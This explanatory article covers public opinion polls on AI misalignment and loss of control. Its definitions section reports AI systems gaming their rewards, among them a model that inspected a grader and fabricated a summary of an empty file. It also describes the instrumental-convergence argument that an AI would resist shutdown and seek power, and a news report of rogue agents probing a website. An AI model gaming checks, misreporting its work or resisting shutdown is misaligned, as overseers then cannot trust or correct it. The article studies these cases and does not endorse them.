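# Public attitudes toward the risk of AI pursuing goals against human interests

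## What the fear is about, and what a human–machine divide means

Surveys of public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) cover many concerns, including lost jobs, faked videos and the fear that an AI system could pursue goals of its own that conflict with human interests. This last fear is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines might surpass human abilities and take control, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński recount in *Position* (2026).

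Researchers now ask how many people share this fear, where it comes from and what it leads people to want from governments and scientists. One proposal is that the fear comes from picturing humans and machines as separate, possibly opposed kinds of thing. A related proposal is that the fear leads people to support stricter rules and more safety research. Testing either proposal requires fixed definitions, because words such as "control" and "alignment" mean quite different things in survey questions, newspapers and technical papers.

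### Goal misalignment

Goal misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from what its makers or users intend. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a clear case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train software to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually repeats the actions that earned more of it. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that software earning a high score would also finish the race.

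Instead, the software found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in a circle to knock them over each time. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the course.

The software outperformed people on the stated target but completely failed to do what the researchers intended. The failure came from a mismatch between what they wanted and the numerical target they wrote, not from a malfunction in the program. Specialists call this mismatch goal misspecification.

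A system can also go wrong when it is given the right goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. The agent had learned something that merely coincided with the goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

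Systems that people use for office work can also behave like the toy systems in the boat and coin examples. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something that nobody wanted. In one setting, the model had to complete a set of tasks, including a summary of an article, but the file for that task was empty. The model was told in the prompt that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right basic format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, found that the file was empty, opened the checking code and then wrote a summary of an article that did not exist.

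All the leading models in the study exploited their instructions at least some of the time in most settings. Reinforcement learning aimed at step-by-step reasoning raised the rate by 32 to 170 percent in four pairs of openly available models. Explicitly telling a model not to exploit a flaw reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the rates shouldn't be taken to describe current systems, but the kind of failure is the same as the boat's.

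The definition does not specify whose intentions count. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these can differ. The circling boat did not do what its developers intended but harmed nobody, while another system might do exactly what its developer wants and work against everyone else. The public fear concerns the most serious case, in which a system's aims conflict with the interests of people in general.

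### From different aims to loss of control

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the usual argument for fearing that a hypothetical AI, better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, could overpower humanity. Whatever final goal such a system had, power and resources would help it reach that goal, and so would preventing people from changing the goal or switching the system off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. If the system's goal differed from human goals and it were able to overpower people, it would have a reason to do so even if it did not hate them.

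One critic of the argument, the philosopher Sharadin, objects that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and that disempowering humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Other writers doubt that advanced AI will pursue a single goal consistently, and instead expect it to have competing habits left over from training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that habits which survive training because they work may well include seeking power. They call the argument credible but not established. Some experts dismiss such scenarios as implausible, while others take the risk of human extinction seriously.

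This argument predicts loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A system with misaligned aims can still be under human control, as the racing boat was, because the researchers could stop the program and write a better reward.

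Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, because a system with the wrong aims might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing them. Even without misalignment, somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, or people could hand over so many decisions that they lose the practical ability to take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the latter separately as passive loss of control.

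Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss the subject at length often never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Influence over one's surroundings is not enough, they point out, because a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a good harvest. On their definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, simply because AI disrupts something they depend on. This is a useful correction, but the definition covers far more than a machine that nobody can switch off, and Chin and colleagues observe that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. The narrower meaning is closer to what people fear when they imagine AI acting against them.

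### Misuse

Misuse is harm that people use AI to do. A criminal who generates malicious software with a chatbot is misusing it, even though the chatbot may be working as its designers planned. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate misuse from misalignment by whether primary responsibility lies with a person who intends harm or with a system whose behaviour departs from what people intended. They add a category for systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, that no single actor intends. They also warn that real cases mix these causes. For example, an attacker might make a system misaligned by corrupting its training.

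The distinction matters in practice because reducing misalignment can make misuse worse. Operators cannot carry out a plan with a system that does not reliably follow their aims. Making it follow them reliably makes it a better tool for everyone, including a would-be dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think other techniques could in principle avoid this.

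Polls often combine these different fears in one question. A respondent who agrees that AI "could get out of control and threaten humanity" may be thinking of a terrorist with a chatbot, a machine that resists shutdown, or a careless company whose software fails at a power station. The pollster records the same answer in each case. A question measures fear of misalignment only if it identifies the AI system's own goals as the source of the danger.

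### Alignment research and AI governance

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and stay correctable. Part of it is asking two questions from systems engineering, "did I build the right system?" and "did I build the system right?" (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). In the boat race, asking the first question would have meant checking whether points captured the aim of the game. Other researchers examine a model's internal workings for signs of trouble, monitor the reasoning it writes out, or use some AI systems to supervise others. The paper lists monitoring of finished systems separately, under "control", but this monitoring also serves to keep systems correctable.

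AI governance consists of the laws, standards, oversight bodies and agreements that direct how people build and use AI. An alignment researcher would fix the boat by rewriting its reward, while a regulator would decide who must test the software before a company sells it, what it may access and who pays for any damage it causes. The Singapore document leaves policy research out of its scope but argues that better methods are not enough. It argues that existing techniques could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will adopt those techniques. Governance also depends on technical research, since a law requiring a safe system achieves little if nobody knows how to build or test one.

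Someone who distrusts regulators may still want public money for laboratories. The word "alignment" adds a complication, because Jha and colleagues find that researchers use it for three different ideals. Some call a system aligned if it reliably does its task. Others mean that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, such as discrimination. A third group means that it will not optimise for undesirable effects in the real world, above all a takeover. The public's fear is closest to this third group's concern.

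These ideals can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable but also more competent, and researchers who worry about takeover may object to the added competence unless it comes with specific safeguards. A survey that reports support for "alignment research" therefore needs to show what respondents took the phrase to mean.

### Imaginaries

Many scholars suspect that beliefs about technology are collective as well as individual. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" to describe this collective side. They work in science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. They defined these imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that are expressed in a nation's scientific and technological projects. Nuclear energy was an early case. The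 idea drew on Benedict Anderson's account of the nation as an imagined community, whose members feel they belong together although most will never meet.

In 2015, Jasanoff revised the definition of an imaginary to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that advances in science and technology could bring about. In plain terms, an imaginary is a widely shared picture of how a technology and society will or should develop together. According to *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, the revised definition extends beyond nation states to companies, social movements and professional societies.

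An imaginary differs from an individual's attitude because it belongs to a group. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre, says in an introduction to the concept that this kind of imagination is found in society more widely, not only in one person's mind. A taxpayer who is indifferent to AI may still help pay for a national AI programme based on other people's picture of the future.

An imaginary also differs from a single story. A million people can enjoy a film about a robot revolt without changing anything they do. Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, ties imaginaries to the money and institutional effort that governments and other powerful groups put behind a vision. Richter cites Bareis and Katzenbach, who found strikingly different AI imaginaries in the United States, China, France and Germany, although the countries' narratives about AI were remarkably similar.

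Applying the concept of an imaginary to fear takes some care, because Jasanoff's definition refers to desirable futures and few people want machines to take over. Richter allows for this by including efforts to prevent a possible future as well as efforts to realise one. A government that founds a safety institute because it expects AI to escape human control is acting on a picture of the future, as is one that subsidises data centres. Measuring an imaginary is harder. Richter describes the ways researchers put the concept into practice as vague and inconsistent across studies. A poll adds up individual attitudes, which may reflect an imaginary, but showing that one exists also requires evidence from budgets, laws or public debate.

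### The human–machine divide

The human–machine divide is the belief that humans and machines are different kinds of thing, together with the traits that people think separate them, such as feeling or moral judgment. People who believe this see the two as opponents only if they also believe that humans and machines have rival interests. People place hammers and humans in separate categories, for example, without fearing hammers. The same belief about machines can also lead to different conclusions. One person may reason that a machine has no inner life, so it wants nothing and cannot turn against anyone. Another may agree that it has no inner life but fear a powerful machine because it lacks sympathy.

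Some scholars dispute the divide itself. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Richter quotes, argues that machines do not arrive with a culture of their own, because "someone is mothering and fathering them". The boat in the lagoon is a fair example, since its odd behaviour followed from the reward that human researchers chose. Misalignment in the technical sense does not require a divide, because it means only that an agent pursues something other than what somebody else intended. An economist could describe a salesman who chases bonuses at the customer's expense in much the same terms.

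A private belief in the human–machine divide becomes part of an imaginary when a group shares it and builds it into institutions. Rules that require a person to review and approve an automated decision before it takes effect are arguably a small example. One reason for these rules is to catch errors, but another is the conviction that certain judgments belong to humans.

### From a picture to a policy

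These concepts form a plausible three-step sequence. People see humans and machines as separate and perhaps opposed, which makes them worry more about misalignment, and that worry makes them more willing to support alignment research and AI governance. Whether each link holds is an empirical question, and one could hold without the other.

If a survey found that people who draw a sharper line between humans and machines are also more afraid of AI, drawing that line might have caused the fear. But an alarming news report might have caused both, or fear might have led people to draw the line more sharply. An experiment gives better evidence if it changes how a randomly chosen group sees the divide and then compares that group's worry with everyone else's, although it may capture only a brief effect.

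It is no safer to assume that worry about misalignment leads to support for AI rules or research. A person who believes that control is already slipping away may see no point in new rules, and a person who distrusts governments may fear AI but still oppose giving officials more power over it. A voter who has never considered misalignment may also support AI laws because of concerns about fraud, jobs or children's safety. To establish the link, a study has to measure worry about misalignment separately from worry about misuse, and support for research separately from support for rules.

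## How many people worry, and how the fear ranks against others

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but more of them worry about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own. Both findings come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30. In the survey, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

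Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the question measured. Someone who chose misuse may also be very afraid of autonomous agents, so 33 percent is the share who fear agents *more* than misuse, and the share who fear them at all is probably larger. The 73 percent overstates fear of misalignment, because the survival question didn't specify a cause and the figure therefore includes fear of misuse.

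### Two more American polls from the same month

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, came closer to asking about AI's own conduct. Most Americans polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though an even larger share had a different worry about the models. The result is consistent with Quinnipiac's, since a majority can worry about AI acting alone even if only a third rank that danger above misuse.

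The phrase "act on their own" excludes misuse but not malfunction, and harming people doesn't necessarily mean harming humanity as a whole.

For the third poll, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on September 13–15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, and asked them to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The total is the 63 percent in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), though many outlets rounded it up to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now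 Terrified of AI*.

Headline writers chose the words "fear" and "terrified." The *Politico* question was about how large people think a risk is, not how much it bothers them. A person may judge the risk moderate and rarely think about it. The top answer is also ambiguous, since "almost certain" could mean that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or that it almost certainly has the potential to. For these reasons, the 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent are better read as rough measurements of related opinions than as a ten-point rise in two weeks.

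### What was in the news

All three polls came out during a month of alarming AI news. Landymore recounts that a researcher had just quit Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, an idea that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. The day it carried the *Politico* results, *The Express Tribune* also reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. Meanwhile, President Trump was dismissing warnings about human extinction.

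The executives' warnings may have influenced some people even though few trust the executives. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the *Politico* respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent considered the warnings marketing.

The evidence is mixed on whether the news caused the high poll numbers. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings, which suggests that the headlines had some effect in Britain. In the United States, one comparison suggests little effect. In March, 55 percent of people polled by Quinnipiac expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, as reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the warnings, the figure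 was 53 percent. Views on human survival may have moved more, since a story about rogue agents bears much more directly on that question.

### Ranking AI's own behaviour against other harms

A poll about one danger cannot show how that danger compares with others. For that, researchers give people a list.

Of 14 possible harms from AI, Australians were most concerned about AI systems acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Lost jobs, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked high. These results come from the first Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), which the University of Queensland and Ready Research ran online with 1,141 adults between January 18 and February 5, 2024. The researchers set quotas for gender, age and region, and used census data to adjust the results to match the population.

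The top-ranked item combines several concerns about how AI itself behaves, and hostile or conflicting goals are only one of them. A customer service chatbot that invents a refund policy, for example, is untrustworthy but isn't working against anybody. Other answers in the survey do suggest that many Australians had serious outcomes in mind. About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Respondents judged AI the third most likely cause of extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid. The survey was funded by the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, part of a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. This doesn't make the answers wrong, but it is a reason to check whether other surveys find the same ranking.

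Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports results from the next wave, which surveyed 933 Australians in 2025. The paper focuses on how much danger people would accept rather than which harm they fear most. Ninety-four percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

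These answers are consistent with the earlier ranking but are not a second test of it. The catastrophes Noetel mentions include biological weapons and nuclear strikes, which people could cause by using AI as a tool, so a respondent who rejects a 1 percent risk may have misuse in mind. The questions also supplied the percentages, so someone who had never thought AI might cause a catastrophe could still sensibly answer that a 5 percent risk is too high.

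An American study produced a different order. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking showed 403 participants descriptions of 16 concerns, one at a time and in random order, and asked them to rate each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Travis M. reports in *What’s scaring people about AI?* that misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. In all three, people use AI against other people. Job elimination came fourth, and ceding more and more control to AI systems came seventh. The possibility that AI itself might suffer came last by a clear margin.

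Ceded control ranked seventh, but the scores below the top three were close together. The study gives good evidence that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worry people more than most of the other items do, and much weaker evidence about the order of the rest. The description of ceded control was also mild. It mentioned software that chooses advertisements and videos, and a gradual loss of human agency. The first section called this passive loss of control, in which no system resists anyone. The Australian item was more alarming because it described AI behaving badly. Differences between the two lists may explain the different rankings just as well as any difference between Australians and Americans.

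The American participants also worried more about society than about themselves. Fifty-five percent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, compared with 35 percent for effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4 percent were more concerned for themselves. This may help explain why so many people worry about human survival even though that worry has little to do with what they expect in their own daily lives.

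The main rival to the fear of losing control of AI is the fear of losing jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten American adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job, and he imagined a "train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the motorway day and night.

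### A widespread worry that few voters put first

Few voters pick AI when asked to choose among all political issues. In Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2 percent of voters chose AI as the most important issue and another 2 percent chose it second. By comparison, 52 percent ranked cost of living first or second, and 27 percent ranked political corruption that high. Taxes and the environment were each chosen by about as many voters as AI.

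Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, shows that even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely rank it among their top issues. *The Argument*, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Twenty-seven percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who considered extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

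One explanation is that people "don't care." They may also rank political issues by what they want politicians to fix soon, and this month's rent is more urgent than an extinction with no date. Some may doubt that any government could prevent it. Others may never have formed a firm opinion about extinction and simply picked an answer when asked. The poll can't show which explanation is right, and both 2026 results predate the September warnings. The gap is still large enough to matter for predicting votes. Respondents can agree that AI may end humanity without ranking it above other concerns, but they have to leave out another issue to choose it as a top one.

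### German academics and the German public

AI experts and the public do not always agree on which dangers are likely. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each participant received a random 15 of the team's 71 short scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat".

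Participants rated each scenario on six-point scales for how likely it was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped the item because the answers closely followed those on personal risk. They converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. The averages across all the scenarios were as follows.

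| Average rating | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Personal risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Usefulness | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The academics saw less risk and more benefit than the public, although their overall verdict was also slightly negative. They expected more of the scenarios to come true, but the public gave higher likelihoods to "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", "AI will destroy humanity" and AI causing personal loneliness. The academics gave higher likelihoods to AI improving health, becoming humorous and favouring certain groups of people. The last of these is a harm, so they were not more optimistic on every subject.

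Risk also counted for more in the public's overall judgment of AI than in academics'. Brauner and colleagues used a regression to estimate how strongly the risks and benefits people saw in AI predicted the value they assigned to it. Benefits were about three times as strong a predictor as risks among academics, and about twice as strong among the public.

The disagreement over human destruction may partly reflect how the two groups used the rating scale. The public's likelihood ratings were bunched together, while the academics' were more spread out. If academics rate a scenario as extremely unlikely and the public avoids extreme ratings, the public will appear more worried about that scenario even if it has no special fear of it. A higher rating than the academics' also doesn't mean that the public considered the outcome probable.

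Brauner and colleagues recruited their academics by inviting about 450 researchers through their own networks and published email addresses, and most did not take part. Of the 119 who remained, 62 described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, and the other 57 as experts or recognised authorities. Their answers fairly reflect what some university researchers think, mainly in Germany, but are a poor guide to opinion inside the companies that build the most advanced systems, where several of the September 2026 warnings originated.

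### Who worries most

Democrats and Republicans differ clearly on some questions about AI risk and hardly at all on others. In the *Politico* poll, 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. The same share of each group called it "almost certain." The gap was wider on how serious the risks of AI are. In a YouGov poll from September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats considered them very serious, compared with 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The parties nearly agreed that AI was advancing too quickly, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying so in a YouGov (2026) survey from late May and early June, along with 59 percent of Independents.

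The partisan gap seems to be new. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no relation between political views and overall concern, although its sample of 403 online participants was too small to rule out a weak one. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 percent of Republicans.

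Young adults are among the heaviest users of AI, but they are also more pessimistic than adults in general about its overall effect. In a late 2025 Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and over to use AI monthly. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults of all ages. Yet in YouGov's survey from May and June, adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to think AI was moving at about the right pace, by 28 percent to 18 percent.

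Fear of job losses may explain some of young people's pessimism about AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. This fear has nothing to do with misalignment, but it would show up just as clearly in answers to a question about whether AI does harm or good.

In the Clearer Thinking study, women were slightly more concerned about AI than men, and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned than others. All the personal characteristics together, including age, education, income, religion and politics, explained only 8 percent of the variation in people's average concern.

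Using AI does not seem to remove the worry either. Rutgers found that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, as were 48 percent of daily users. Knowledge is less consistently related to concern. Self-rated knowledge made no difference in the Clearer Thinking study. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another in which people with more technical competence trusted it more. The effect may well depend on the kind of knowledge, such as whether people have learned how a chatbot works or how it can fail.

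### Changes since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series of repeated questions. Since 2021, it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In November 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited, and in December 2022, 38 percent were. By August 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely known, the share had jumped to 52 percent. It has stayed within two points of that since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18 to 9 percent over the whole period.

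Other repeated questions show more recent movement.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Bentley–Gallup, in Semafor | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | nearly 40% (2026) |
| Rutgers University | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
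| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI (voters) | 56% (late 2023) | 63% (late 2025) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |

The flat Pew series and the rising numbers in the table are compatible. Pew asks which of two feelings is stronger, so a person who was mildly concerned in 2023 and furious in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Pew's question would therefore not detect the kind of rise in anger that Rutgers found. People may also have grown more pessimistic about specific matters, such as employment, while their general feeling about AI has stayed the same.

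None of these questions is about AI turning against people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers one that comes closer, whether people are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The difference suggests that politics affects how people respond to warnings about AI and to its technical progress, perhaps because liberals distrust the companies building AI or a president who plays down the danger.

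## Why polls on the same fear give different numbers

Between April and August 2023, several pollsters asked people about AI as a cause of human extinction and got widely different results. One of the highest figures comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which 47.9 percent of American adults agreed with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction" (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). The lowest comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that asked 2,444 Americans to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, and 4 percent picked AI.

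The polling companies YouGov and Roy Morgan got results in between. YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to end humanity and how concerned they were about that possibility. Roy Morgan asked Australians a yes-or-no question about whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 20% said yes (*Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves*, 2023).

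| Poll (2023) | Question | Worried answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues, US | Agree or disagree that AI is likely to cause extinction | 47.9% |
| YouGov, US | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, US | Very or somewhat likely that AI will end the human race | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, US | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Roy Morgan, Australia | Yes or no, a risk within two decades | 20% |
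| Rethink Priorities, US | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, US | Single most likely cause of extinction | 4% |

When Roy Morgan repeated its question in October 2025, the share saying yes had risen to 25 percent (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025). That is still about half the AIMS figure.

The date doesn't explain the gap, since Roy Morgan ran its first poll only weeks after the AIMS interviews and got an even lower number. Nationality probably doesn't either. In the SARA survey of early 2024, about one in three Australians considered extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely, more than the 22 percent of Americans who told Rethink Priorities the same. Going by the literal wording, more people should have said yes to Roy Morgan than agreed with the AIMS statement, because something can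 be a risk without being likely.

### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with any statement a researcher shows them, perhaps because disagreeing feels rude. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's 1999 estimate that the effect is around 10 percent.

Two other AIMS results suggest that people's habit of agreeing with statements affected the answers. When Anthis and colleagues asked about the pace of AI development and offered a choice of answers, 48.9 percent said it was too fast. Yet 71 percent agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI down. Some people who were unsure about the pace may have supported regulation out of caution, but a ready-made statement is also easy to agree with.

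In the same survey, 57.2 percent agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". Added to the 47.9 percent who expected extinction, that makes 105 percent, so if both figures count the whole sample, at least one person in 20 agreed with both statements. These people may have been agreeing out of habit, or they may have meant both answers, because humans could keep full control of AI and use it to destroy one another.

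A question worded the other way also gets a majority. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Opinion may have changed in the two years between the surveys, but a reader who saw only one of them would think public opinion was more settled than it is.

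Acquiescence cannot explain the whole AIMS figure. Only 29.8 percent agreed that the welfare of AI systems is one of the most important social issues in the world, compared with 72.4 percent who said something similar about AI safety, so most people were not agreeing with everything. Even if acquiescence added ten points to the extinction item, about 38 percent would still have agreed. People also say yes to yes-or-no questions out of politeness, so acquiescence probably raised Roy Morgan's number too.

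Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a poll shows them. Roy Morgan guarded against this elsewhere in its survey by showing half the respondents the statement that AI creates more problems than it solves and the other half the reverse, so that the tendency pushed the two halves in opposite directions. It did not do this for its question about extinction.

### Two decades or forever

The AIMS statement gave no time frame. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in 2400 could agree with it and truthfully tell Roy Morgan that there is no risk in the next two decades.

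In a Rethink Priorities poll, 9 percent of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent thought it was within 50 years. YouGov found a similar pattern for the end of humanity from any cause, which 18 percent considered likely in the next decade and 51 percent in the next thousand years.

Deadlines matter less for some subjects. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, and randomly gave each person one time frame (10 years, 20 years, 50 years or none). The answers did not differ detectably. With only one version in front of them, people could not compare deadlines and adjust their answers. Extinction also differs from employment because the chance that it will have happened can only grow with time. The missing deadline is therefore a good candidate for the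 largest cause of the gap between AIMS and Roy Morgan, although no experiment has tested this on the extinction question.

### Likely, concerned and worried

People can consider an event likely without being concerned about it. In YouGov's poll, 62 percent thought an act of God was likely to end humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about one. For AI the two numbers were almost the same, with 44 percent considering it likely and 46 percent concerned.

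Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" is ambiguous. A respondent might use the word to report how likely they think extinction is, how terrible it would be or how anxious it makes them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) gives the choice between "worry" and "fear" as another example of wording that may change the result.

Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Seventy-two percent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so the share who worried a lot about extinction was almost certainly no larger. Quinnipiac's finding that 73 percent are concerned about human survival therefore may not mean that many people worry about it often, though much has happened in AI since 2023 and daily worry may have grown.

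### Rating dangers or choosing among them

YouGov had people rate nine possible causes of extinction separately. Respondents could call all of them likely, and a quarter said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could pick up to three causes from a list. Only 2 percent picked aliens, and the figure for AI also fell, to 16 percent, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice, 4 percent picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war.

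These results do not conflict. A person who sees a one-in-five chance that AI will end humanity and a one-in-four chance that nuclear war will do it should pick nuclear war when asked to choose one cause, and the poll won't record that person's serious fear of AI. Ratings can overstate fear, because respondents can call as many dangers likely as they wish. The alien result suggests that some of the people who rate AI as a likely cause don't firmly expect it.

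Naming a danger can also make people more concerned. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov's 2023 poll found that 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons doing so. Logically, nobody should be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction from any cause. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general event that includes it.

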